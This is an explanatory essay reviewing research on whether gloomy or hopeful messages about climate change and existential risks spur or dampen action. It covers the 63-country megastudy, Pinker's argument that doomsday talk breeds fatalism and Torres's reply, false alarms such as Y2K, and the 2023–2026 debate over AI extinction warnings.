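In 2016 the Australian psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported an experiment in which some people read an encouraging message about progress in reducing carbon emissions and others read a pessimistic one. Those who read the encouraging message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves and felt less distressed, but they were also less motivated to help limit it.

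Hornsey and Fielding attributed the lower motivation to the lower distress. They randomly assigned readers to messages, so they could show that the message affected distress. They could not control how distressed each reader became, so their evidence linking distress to motivation is only correlational.

The two results are compatible because the hopeful messages differed. Feinberg and Willer's hopeful article described solutions, while Hornsey and Fielding's described progress the world had already made. People who read that emissions are coming under control may reasonably conclude that others are dealing with the problem. Readers learn that their help is needed when an article explains that a carbon tax would work if enough voters demanded it.

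Researchers have also tested hopeful and gloomy emails with real petitions, which is valuable because it records what people do. The results again conflict. *Code red for humanity* describes three experiments by Adam Levine and Reuben Kline, in which people were more likely to sign a petition or join an organisation after a positive email about clean energy policies. In five experiments by Melissa Michelson and Stephanie DeMora, supporters of an environmental group in Washington were more likely to sign after a negative email.

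One explanation is that bad news works best on people who are already committed, since they know what to do about it. *Code red for humanity* tested this in 2021 on 308 supporters of Canadian environmental organisations and predicted that a negative message would lead to more action than a positive one. The positive message led to more, even though both groups had a specific, effective action they could take immediately. Only 9% of the people contacted had answered the first survey, two years earlier, so these 308 were unusually willing participants. The study also took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people may have been less receptive to warnings about another emergency.

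### The dispute over "The Uninhabitable Earth"

On 9 July 2017, *New York* magazine published David Wallace-Wells's 7,300-word article, which soon became the most-read piece in the magazine's history. The article described famine, deadly heat and diseases escaping from melting ice. It said little about what action would involve, so it was doom-focused. The Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, which defended the article, called it a thought experiment about what could happen if humanity failed to cut emissions dramatically.

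Three days later the *Washington Post* published a reply by the climate scientist Michael Mann, the science writer Susan Joy Hassol and the cartoonist Tom Toles. Its headline called doomsday scenarios "as harmful as climate change denial". They argued that fear leads people to disengage from the problem or doubt it, much as O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, and Feinberg and Willer, had suggested. Wallace-Wells thought complacency was the greater danger.

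Many scientists instead criticized the article's accuracy. Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* gave it a credibility score of −0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2. That score does not measure the article's effect on readers. People may join a campaign after reading an exaggerated article, or despair after reading an accurate one.

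Neither side had measured how readers reacted to the article. Its huge readership shows that the subject did not put people off reading, but it does not show what they did next.

### A test in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues later tested a text much like Wallace-Wells's on a far larger scale. Nearly 250 researchers took part, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). They surveyed people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023, mostly through online panels. Of the 83,927 people who finished the survey, 59,440 passed the attention checks and correctly completed a practice task.

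Vlasceanu and colleagues invited other researchers to propose ways of encouraging climate action and chose 11 of the 36 proposals. They randomly assigned each participant to one of these interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Each group had roughly 5,000 people.

The "negative emotion" intervention used a text that closely follows the opening of "The Uninhabitable Earth". The text told readers who feared mainly for polar bears, glaciers and coastlines that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Participants rated feelings such as hope, fear and helplessness before and after reading the text, which was shown with pictures.

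Participants then answered questions about belief in climate change, support for policies and willingness to share information, in random order. Finally, they did a deliberately tedious task, searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could stop whenever they liked, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they completed, up to eight.

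| Outcome | Measure | Most effective intervention | Gloomy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Four statements, rated from 0 to 100 | Making its effects feel closer (+2.3 points) | No fall on average |
| Policy support | Nine policies, rated from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to a future adult who is now a child (+2.6 points) | No fall on average |
| Sharing | Willing to post a climate message, yes or no | The gloomy text (+12.1%) | +12.1% |
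| Effort | Pages completed, from 0 to 8 | None beat the control group | Appeared to fall |

The effects on belief and policy support were small. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Vlasceanu and colleagues also asked academics and members of the public to predict the American results. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Voelkel and colleagues also found small effects on belief and policy support in the United States, which they said showed the limits of short messages.

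#### Sharing

The study's clearest result about gloomy messages is that they caused people to share more. Under the researchers' model, there is a 94% chance that the true increase is between 9.8% and 14.6% (the 94% credible interval). Sharing rose even among people who generally did not believe in climate change. The analysis left out the third of participants who did not use social media.

Participants chose whether to post a message saying that skipping meat and dairy at two out of three meals could cut food-related emissions by 60% and was "an easy way to fight" climate change. People who had just read frightening predictions about climate change were more willing to share this remedy, so the text probably had not convinced them that nothing would help. Posting takes only a moment, though, so some may simply have wanted to show their concern.

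#### Policy support among doubters

The gloomy text did not reduce policy support on average, but it appeared to reduce it among people with low to moderate belief in climate change (0 to about 65 out of 100). If this were right, it would matter a great deal to campaigners, because these are the people they most need to persuade. It would also fit Feinberg and Willer's theory.

But the researchers measured people's beliefs only after the intervention. They estimated each person's earlier belief by subtracting the intervention's estimated effect at that level of belief. People at the same level may have reacted differently, so the estimates could show a backfire effect that did not happen.

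For example, suppose ten people start with a belief of 50. The gloomy text moves five of them to 70 and makes them more supportive of climate policies. The other five, who were less supportive from the start, do not change. When the researchers subtract the average effect from everyone, the five who were persuaded do not return to 50. The gloomy group therefore appears to be missing its most supportive members at moderate levels of belief, while the control group still has all of its own. A comparison at those levels would show lower policy support in the gloomy group, although the text made nobody less supportive.

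There is no evidence that this happened, and the adjustments were small because the average effects were small. But messages were randomly assigned only across the sample as a whole, so the apparent backfire among doubters is weaker evidence than the overall result. A new experiment could test it by asking about belief before showing the messages.

#### Tree planting

Four interventions appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted: the gloomy text, the exercise that made climate change feel closer, the letter to the future and an appeal to work together. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some interventions may have made the problem seem so vast that planting a few trees looked futile, which would be evidence of fatalism leading to inaction.

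They also suggest a more mundane explanation. The interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took the longest, and the tree task came last in a survey that participants expected to take about 15 minutes. Someone who spends four minutes on the gloomy text and the questions about feelings has three and a half minutes less for finding numbers in the tree task than someone who spends half a minute reading Dickens, and may stop sooner without feeling any despair.

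Two of the interventions support this explanation. The appeal to work together, a flier followed by 15 questions, did not describe catastrophe, yet it also appeared to reduce planting. The letter, which asked people to describe their own efforts to leave a healthy planet behind, raised policy support more than any other intervention, so it probably did not make people feel hopeless.

When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each intervention, five interventions other than the gloomy text increased tree planting. One of the five told people what share of their compatriots regard climate change as a global emergency. Without the adjustment, that intervention reduced tree planting. Some negative effects remained after the adjustment, but the researchers do not report in the main text whether the gloomy text's effect was one of them.

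The adjustment is also an imperfect test, because the researchers randomly assigned the interventions but not the time each person spent on them. Someone who reads slowly and carefully may also be more willing to check numbers for charity. A better experiment would make every intervention, including the control, take equally long, or give some participants the tree task first.

The study's evidence supports only the claim that people who had spent several minutes on a gloomy exercise did somewhat less of a dull task soon afterwards. It does not establish that doom makes people post but stops them acting. The study's abstract says that several interventions "even reduced tree planting" and does not mention time. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes the gloomy text as having a "robust backfire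 effect" on behaviour.

Even that difference seems to have been modest. In the control group, 53.1% of people completed all eight pages, compared with 50.7% of the whole sample. Searching for numbers is also a poor stand-in for political action, because it requires patience but no confidence that other people will join in or that a government will listen. Within every group, including the one given gloomy material, people who supported climate policies more strongly planted more trees.

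### A week of bad news

*Fanning the flames or burning out?* (Skurka, Myrick and Yang, 2023) reports two experiments that exposed people to threatening climate messages on several consecutive days, which is closer to a steady stream of bad news than a single gloomy text is.

In the first experiment, participants read a different threatening news story on each of three days. Their fear did not fade with repetition. The paper reports no consistent effect on hope. A press account, *Doom-and-gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences* (Sliman, 2023), quotes Myrick as saying that hope fell, but the paper is the more reliable source.

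The second experiment lasted seven days and used headlines presented as Twitter posts, in a high-threat and a low-threat version. In an example from BIV's *Does 'doom-and-gloom' climate news motivate or paralyze you?*, one group read that summers could become "too hot for humans", beside a picture of a melting, glowing Earth. The other group read that summers could be warmer than usual for many people, beside an ordinary picture of the planet.

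Fear and intentions to act rose, then levelled off after about six exposures. People's belief that they could make a difference rose steadily throughout the week, and so did the importance they gave to climate change. Critics of doom-focused coverage would have expected helplessness to grow instead. Skurka and his colleagues concluded that repeated stories were "unlikely to lead to apathy".

These changes over time were much the same for both sets of headlines, so the threatening content does not explain them. Myrick attributes them to seeing the subject covered every day, which would be an agenda-setting effect. Answering the same questions every day could also have made climate change seem more important, whatever the headlines said. The experiment therefore provides good causal evidence about the difference between high and low threat, but weaker evidence about the effect of a week of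 coverage. People who saw the high-threat headlines were generally more willing to share them than people who saw the low-threat ones.

The participants in both experiments were mostly young, female and already concerned about climate change. They had also agreed to keep reading, whereas discouraged readers can normally switch to other news. The effects of a week's reading may not last for years.

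### Fear and dread

Surveys often treat fear, worry and dread as interchangeable. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) asked about them separately in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*. They analysed answers from 418 UK participants in the 63-country project, who rated how strongly they currently felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 100, at the end of the survey.

People who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. None of the other eight emotions had a statistically significant link with policy support. After rescaling policy support to run from 0 to 100, the result can be written as:

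policy support = constant + 0.12 × fear − 0.16 × dread + terms for the other emotions and gender

For two people who both rate their fear at 70 and match on everything else, the model predicts about 8 points less support from one who rates dread at 70 than from one who rates it at 20. If a news story raised both fear and dread by 20 points, their effects on support would roughly cancel out.

That last step assumes that the emotions cause the support, which this study cannot show. Gradidge and colleagues did not assign anyone to feel fear or dread, and they asked about feelings after policies. They also asked how people felt in general, so someone dreading a hospital appointment would have scored high on dread. Most participants had just completed one of the 11 climate interventions, which could have influenced both their feelings and their answers about policy.

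The links may also be due to chance. Gradidge and colleagues tested ten emotions against belief, policy support and tree planting. One or two of those 30 tests should look significant even if no emotion matters, and three did. They rightly disregarded the third, a link between anger and tree planting, because the ten emotions together did not predict planting. The ten emotions and gender together explained only about 5% of the variation in policy support.

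Gradidge and colleagues suggest that dread may be a very intense fear that leads people to protect themselves from the message, as in Witte's model. In everyday English, dread can also mean waiting for something one expects to happen anyway, which is closer to fatalism. Respondents rated only the single word, so the survey cannot show which meaning they had in mind. If dread meant fatalism, feelings of helplessness should also have been associated with lower support, but they were not.

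The distinction between fear and dread is still worth testing properly. An experiment could compare two equally frightening articles, one describing a disaster that governments could still avert and the other describing the same disaster as inevitable. Until someone does this, advice to arouse fear but avoid dread goes beyond the evidence.

### Dark and bright futures

Two American experiments compared bleak visions of the future with attractive ones. In *Can you picture it?* (2024), Troy, Norman and colleagues randomly assigned 382 adults to read one of four blog posts. "Our Dark Climate Future" described the increased flooding and disease the world would face in 2040 if people failed to come together. "Our Bright Climate Future" described what people could achieve if they did come together. The third post combined the two, and the fourth, a control, was about washing hands. Readers then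 rated their reactions from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Dark | Bright | Both | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 3.88 | 2.07 | 3.21 | 1.63 |
| Hope | 2.52 | 3.99 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Arguing against the post | 3.09 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 2.86 |
| Intention to take climate action | 4.20 | 3.78 | 3.68 | 3.65 |

The dark post made people more afraid and less hopeful than the control did. The bright post did not make people significantly more hopeful than the control did, and it did not make a positive future easier to imagine. It also provoked more disagreement. Some readers may have found it unrealistic, and others may have disliked its vision, in which burning fossil fuels could become illegal.

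The four groups' intentions to act did not differ significantly (p = 0.07), so Troy and colleagues could not conclude that any post increased them. However, the dark post's readers had the highest average, 0.55 points above the control group (d = 0.32), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.0. That interval is not adjusted for comparing several pairs of groups, so it is weak evidence that the dark post increased intentions. It is better evidence against a large reduction, which should have occurred if bleak stories generally discourage readers.

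Before showing anyone a post, Troy and colleagues also asked whether people thought society could tackle climate change together. They estimated that the dark post raised intentions through fear by 0.90 points among people who strongly believed this, but by only 0.25 points among those whose belief was weak. The post's effect on fear is causal, but the link between fear and intentions is correlational.

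Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 interventions on 7,624 American adults. Participants rated whether they intended to do more or less of seven individual actions, such as eating vegan meals, and five collective ones, such as volunteering. In the most effective intervention, people imagined and wrote about themselves living through a bad future that could result from failing to address climate change. Imagining a fictional character in that situation also raised intentions, but imagining a good future did not, either for oneself or for a character.

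The most effective exercise increased fear, anger and people's sense of risk. This result counts against the view that communicators should replace bleak futures with inspiring ones. Michael Mann, who had criticised Wallace-Wells eight years earlier, co-wrote the paper. It is consistent with his earlier criticism because the exercise presented the disaster as preventable and then gave people a list of things they could do.

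The experiment also raises doubts about how much efficacy matters. Telling people how much various actions would reduce emissions increased their belief that those actions work, but not their intention to take them. Imagining the disaster increased intentions but not that belief. Perhaps most participants already thought the actions would help and needed a stronger reason to act. That would fit the finding by Peters, Ruiter and Kok that greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high.

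These results are about intentions, which people often don't act on. Sinclair and colleagues tested some interventions in a second wave but compared them with the original control group, so those comparisons are not fully randomized. People who spend several minutes imagining and describing their own future may also react more strongly than people skimming a news story.

In *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, Hart and Feldman (2016) tested material closer to journalism. They gave a national sample versions of a news story with different messages about people's chances of influencing climate policy. Some versions addressed whether ordinary people can take part in politics, others whether the government would respond, and others whether the proposed measures would work.

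Reading a single story that portrayed the government as unresponsive made people less likely to believe that it would listen. This is causal evidence that news can weaken one of the beliefs people need in order to think political action is worthwhile. Stories that were positive about ordinary people's ability to take part made readers more confident that they could do so. Other statements about efficacy, including whether climate measures would work, had little effect on readers' beliefs.

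People who held any of these beliefs more strongly were also more willing to take part in climate politics, but that link is correlational. Hart and Feldman's result suggests that reporters can discourage readers without describing a catastrophe. A calm article about a deadlocked parliament might do more to convince people that political action is useless than a terrifying article about floods.

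## Pinker's argument that doomsday talk breeds fatalism, 2018 to 2026

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has made perhaps the best-known case that warnings of catastrophe discourage people. In a 2018 essay for the *Globe and Mail*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he objected to doomsday talk about many threats, including resource shortages, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence. He still considered climate change and nuclear war real and unsolved problems, and he wanted people to rank the dangers and work on reducing them.

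Pinker thought that talk of doom did harm in three ways. First, governments act on false alarms, which can cause catastrophes. Second, people have limited money, brainpower and anxiety, so far-fetched dangers take some of these away from genuine ones. Third, reasonable people may conclude that humanity is "screwed" and stop making sacrifices to save it, which he called the greatest danger. He complained that few writers on technological risk thought about the psychological effects of this "drumbeat of doom".

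Pinker worries both that false alarms could make people do too much, such as start a war, and that fatalism could make them do too little. Both could happen, for instance if alarm spurs governments to act but discourages voters, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

### The survey behind the claim

Pinker's main evidence of fatalism was a 2013 survey. He reported that most people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that the future looked grim and that we therefore had to focus on looking after "ourselves and those we love". He reported this correctly but left out the results that would help a reader interpret it.

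In *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia through an online panel. About 54% put the chance that our way of life would end in the next 100 years at 50% or more, and 24% put the chance that humans would be wiped out that high.

Respondents then said whether they agreed with the six statements below. Randle and Eckersley wrote the first two to express nihilism, the next two to express religious fundamentalism and the last two to express activism.

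| Statement, in short | End of way of life: under 50% | 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so look after ourselves and those we love | 42% | 52% | 44% | 60% |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 35% | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27% | 44% | 29% | 58% |
| Return to traditional religious teachings | 31% | 39% | 31% | 47% |
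| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement | 70% | 66% | 69% | 65% |

The majority that Pinker cited was 52%, but 42% of the less pessimistic respondents agreed with the same statement. The 10-point gap is too large to be sampling error, and it was 16 points among people who thought extinction likely. Pessimists were therefore more inclined to turn to their families, but they were just as likely as everyone else to say that we need to transform our way of life.

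Respondents rated each statement separately, so they could agree with both, and many must have. If 52 of every 100 pessimists agreed with the first statement in the table and 79 agreed that we need to transform our way of life, then at least 31 of the 52 whom Pinker presented as having given up also endorsed sweeping change. The two views are compatible, since a parent can put family first and still vote for a treaty.

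The first statement is also a poor measure of fatalism. It combines a forecast with a conclusion, and anyone who thinks a collapse is likely will be inclined to agree with the forecast. The statement does not include the claim that nothing can prevent the catastrophe.

The activist statements are vague calls for change that nearly everyone can agree with. They name no law and commit nobody to doing anything, so the results do not show that pessimists are as politically active as other people. Pinker could also point out that pessimists favoured the milder activist statement, about a global movement, slightly less than others did.

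### What the correlation allows

Even a perfect measure of fatalism would not have shown that expecting the end *causes* fatalism. People who have already withdrawn into private life may become more pessimistic about the world, or something else may cause both. Randle and Eckersley found that people who thought extinction more likely reported more stress (a correlation of 0.15) and more concern about their personal lives (0.23).

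An invented example shows how much a third factor could explain. Suppose that a third of the public is gloomy by temperament. Among these people, half put the chance of extinction at 50% or more, and 70% agree that we have to look after ourselves and those we love. Among everyone else, the figures are 11% and 37%. Suppose also that within each group, what people expect has no bearing on whether they agree.

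Gloomy people would then make up about 69% of those who think extinction likely and 22% of the rest, so the shares agreeing would be:

extinction likely: 0.69 × 70% + 0.31 × 37% ≈ 60%

extinction less likely: 0.22 × 70% + 0.78 × 37% ≈ 44%

The figures in this example match those in the survey, yet nobody in the example has turned inward because they expect extinction. The real explanation may be different, but the survey cannot rule this one out.

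Pinker's argument also requires the "drumbeat" to have made people pessimistic, but Randle and Eckersley did not analyse what their respondents read or watched. They thought the answers probably expressed a general unease about the future more than a considered estimate of particular risks. They shared some of Pinker's worry and warned that a loss of hope could erode people's faith in society, but they also thought that seeing the danger might drive a greater effort to confront it. People in their study who thought extinction more likely were also more concerned about global problems (a correlation of 0.26), which counts against apathy in the sense of low concern.

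People also don't always act on what they tell pollsters about doomsday. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide said the end was near. About 8% named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. If people can say that the world is about to end and still manage their finances as usual, their answers are weak evidence that they have given up.

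The experiments described in earlier sections test causation more directly, and most do not support Pinker's argument. *The Day After* did not weaken viewers' belief that they could influence politics, and a week of threatening climate headlines did not make people feel helpless. The clearest result in his favour came from a news story about an unresponsive government rather than one about catastrophe.

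### Who or what will end the world

In Randle and Eckersley's results, 58% of people who thought extinction likely expected a final conflict between good and evil, twice the share among the rest and the widest gap in the results. Some of the pessimism that Pinker blamed on modern prophets of doom may therefore come from much older religious beliefs about the end of the world.

In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about such beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime, but the sample was recruited for religious variety and may not represent the country as a whole.

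UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a university press release, lists the five dimensions on which these beliefs differ:

- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much control one personally has over it
- whether it will be good or bad

Personal control is close to self-efficacy. The other dimensions have no equivalent in most research on frightening messages, where everyone involved assumes the disaster would be bad.

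Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to consider one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how serious it was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) gives martial law and spending a massive share of the national budget as examples of extreme action.

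People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who expected humans to cause the end also took the risks more seriously. Those who expected God to cause it supported such action less. They come closest to fatalism, since they would believe no law could stop a divine plan. But news stories about warming or AI describe dangers that people are creating.

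People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect. But they also supported extreme action more strongly, which puzzled the researchers.

These links held after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. They remain correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned risks to participants but did not assign their beliefs. In the press release, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. The survey does not establish that, and its results for people who expect humans to bring about the end of the world soon suggest the opposite.

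They do not show that alarm is harmless either. Someone who would accept martial law to prevent a disaster is not apathetic, but could support a policy that does great damage. That risk is closer to Pinker's fear of false alarms than to his fear of fatalism.

### Torres's critique and Pinker's reply

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, replied to Pinker almost paragraph by paragraph in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2019). Torres found no data behind Pinker's supporting claim that Americans suffer from "collapse anxiety", a fear that civilisation may implode and nobody can prevent it. Pinker had taken the idea from the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who in Torres's view had merely asserted it.

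Torres also objected to Pinker's use of the line that humanity is "screwed". The line came from a review of a book about nuclear weapons, whose author meant that somebody would probably use one again, not that extinction was certain. According to Torres, hardly any serious scholar of existential risk thinks we are doomed no matter what we do. The astronomer Martin Rees, for example, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century unless it changed course. Torres compared this to a doctor who tells a patient to change their habits or face a 50% chance of dying.

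Pinker replied in January 2019 that he had borrowed the "screwed" line as a pithy introduction to fatalism and had never claimed that the reviewer agreed with him. He dismissed the existential threat from AI as "completely hypothetical" and suggested that Torres was defending a career built on warning about it. His reply included no new evidence that warnings make people fatalistic.

Torres was right that Pinker had not shown that doomsday talk causes fatalism, and the distinction between a conditional warning and a prophecy is important, though it describes what scholars write. A newspaper can easily report Rees's odds and leave out the "unless". Torres's suggestion that fear spurs people to act relied largely on personal experience and the example of David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. But people who make a career of preventing catastrophe are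 especially unlikely to be fatalists.

The two also disagreed about whether people's emotions about these risks matter. Pinker conceded that emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Torres replied that this is when they matter most, because a real danger has to be described in a way that leads people to act. Torres's argument is stronger, since how people feel about a real risk may affect whether they reduce it.

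### The budget of worry

Pinker's claim that "you can't worry about everything" is a version of the "finite pool of worry", an idea that psychologists trace to a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. In the usual example, Elke Weber and her colleagues found that as farmers in the Argentine Pampas became more worried about the climate, they became less worried about politics, although the political risks had not changed.

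In Randle and Eckersley's survey, people who were more concerned about global issues were also more concerned about their own lives (a correlation of 0.49). This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because the correlation compares different people, and some may have a bigger pool of worry than others. A proper test has to follow the same people as a new threat appears.

Darrick Evensen and his colleagues surveyed a panel of British residents about climate change in April 2019, and surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. The participants rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid.

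Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh reached a different conclusion using Twitter data. Between 2019 and 2021, people posted fewer tweets about climate change when Covid cases and deaths were higher, and those tweets contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. But someone who stops posting about a subject may still be worried about it.

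Matthew Sisco, Weber and their colleagues separated the two possibilities in a 2023 paper that used tweets and surveys. Attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but people who worried more about Covid tended to worry more about climate change too. Weber, to her credit, helped test an idea she had done much to popularise.

The evidence therefore favours a finite pool of attention over a finite pool of worry. Even the Covid-19 pandemic did not noticeably reduce Britons' concern about the climate, so an occasional article about nanobots is unlikely to. Alarming stories could still draw attention away from other issues, and front-page space, parliamentary time and money are also limited.

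In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) makes a complaint like Pinker's from a different political position. Researchers have directly tested whether stories about AI causing human extinction distract readers from present harms.

### When alarms prove false

Pinker's examples of harmful false alarms were the "missile gap" and the invasion of Iraq. In the late 1950s, American politicians and journalists warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq partly out of fear of a nuclear weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

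Both alarms contributed to great harm, but neither is a clear-cut case. The United States went on building missiles for years after it knew there was no missile gap, so the false alarm cannot have been the only motive. Torres objected that George W. Bush's case against Iraq was politically motivated and partly based on cherry-picked intelligence, unlike the warnings of scientists. Torres also listed alarms that were justified, such as those about Nazi Germany and the ozone layer. The examples show that the damage depends on the remedy people adopt, since a false alarm that leads to an inspection does much less harm than one that leads to an invasion.

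False alarms might also do harm by making people ignore the next warning. In laboratory experiments that Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, people threatened with an electric shock that never came reacted less fearfully to the next threat. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornado records from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

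False alarms do not always make people lose faith in warnings. Many South Carolinians prepared for Hurricane Bertha in July 1996, but it came ashore elsewhere. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found little sign that this false alarm influenced who evacuated when Hurricane Fran approached two months later. Residents could see that forecasters had been reasonable, since a storm can be dangerous even if it turns away at the last moment.

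Stating the odds may also help. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn gave people a series of forecasts and had them decide when to treat roads against ice. False alarms reduced their trust somewhat, but they made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

Warnings of extinction differ from storm warnings because most have no date, so people rarely get to see one fail. Even a quiet decade says little about a warning expressed as a probability. Suppose that one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years at 20%, another puts it at 1%, and a reader considers them equally credible. If nothing happens, the reader's confidence in the gloomier forecaster should fall only slightly:

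0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 45%

Readers may be less forgiving if they remember the 20% as a prediction that the world would end. Precise dates make this worse. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, includes an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that its authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that 2027 was then about six weeks away. He adds that their median estimates were somewhat later. Headlines can easily omit that distinction, and the title will look like a failed prediction if 2027 passes without incident.

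### The millennium bug

Pinker discussed the Y2K or "millennium" bug at greater length than any other false alarm. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. During the 1990s, experts and officials warned of wiped bank balances, failing power stations and worse. Organisations around the world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

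Pinker, who had once programmed in assembly language, concluded that the Y2K threat had been barely more serious than a street preacher's warning of doomsday. He compared the programmers who took credit for averting disaster to a man who sells elephant repellent and cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. His best evidence was that many countries and small businesses did not prepare and had no problems either. The economist John Quiggin made a similar argument in 2005.

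Torres replied that Pinker's own source was more balanced. Pinker had cited a *New York Times* article and an accompanying Retro Report documentary, which concluded that much of the alarm was overblown but that there had been legitimate concerns. According to the documentary, most embedded chips had not needed fixing. But it also cited the US Senate's final report, which found that government and industry had averted a crisis, while perhaps spending 30% too much. Lessons from the work later helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

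The comparison with unprepared countries is a sensible test, but it probably understates what the repairs achieved. Once a software company had corrected a program, customers everywhere could install the new version, including those who had spent nothing on the problem. Countries that did little also tended to rely less on old mainframes. And the bug caused harm in some places where nobody had fixed it. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

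Y2K was probably a real fault whose dangers were much exaggerated. Repairs to banking and government systems prevented serious trouble, but planes were never going to fall from the sky. Pinker's comparison with elephant repellent goes too far, because programmers could find the faulty code and test what it did.

Y2K fits poorly with the claim that doomsday talk breeds fatalism, whether or not the spending was justified. The predictions were as lurid as any about AI, and organisations responded with an enormous, largely successful programme of routine work. They had advantages that campaigners on existential risk usually lack: a known fault, a fixed deadline and, for each system, an owner who would suffer if it failed.

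### Pinker and the AI warnings of 2026

In 2018 Pinker listed annihilation by AI among the threats he considered the Y2K bugs of the 21st century. He argued that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would know to test it before giving it control.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Alexander has estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs over the search for truth, but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth but called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

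On 18 November Pinker was listed first among the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement before the company's public share sale. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power.

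People could sign the statement without believing in AI doom. It attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic and condemns the company for acting against it, so a sceptic could sign because of the hypocrisy alone. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories included Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Torres also signed, as did Bregman, who had told readers to panic.

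Pinker's signature is therefore no evidence that he had changed his mind about extinction, and what he published afterwards suggests he had not. Five days later he again mocked the idea that AI would exterminate humanity, in an essay whose subtitle distinguished "AI safety" from "AI doom". On 27 November he discussed the same doubts on a podcast, which its host introduced in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

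## Experiments on AI extinction messages, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, argued in *Time* that a pause was too little and that governments should shut the work down. The one-sentence statement on extinction, which put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, came out on 30 May. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

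When Pinker and Torres argued about how people react to such warnings, they had almost no evidence from people who had read one. Researchers and campaigners have since tested messages about AI on audiences ranging from a Harvard lecture hall to 10,800 people online.

### Before and after a real news item

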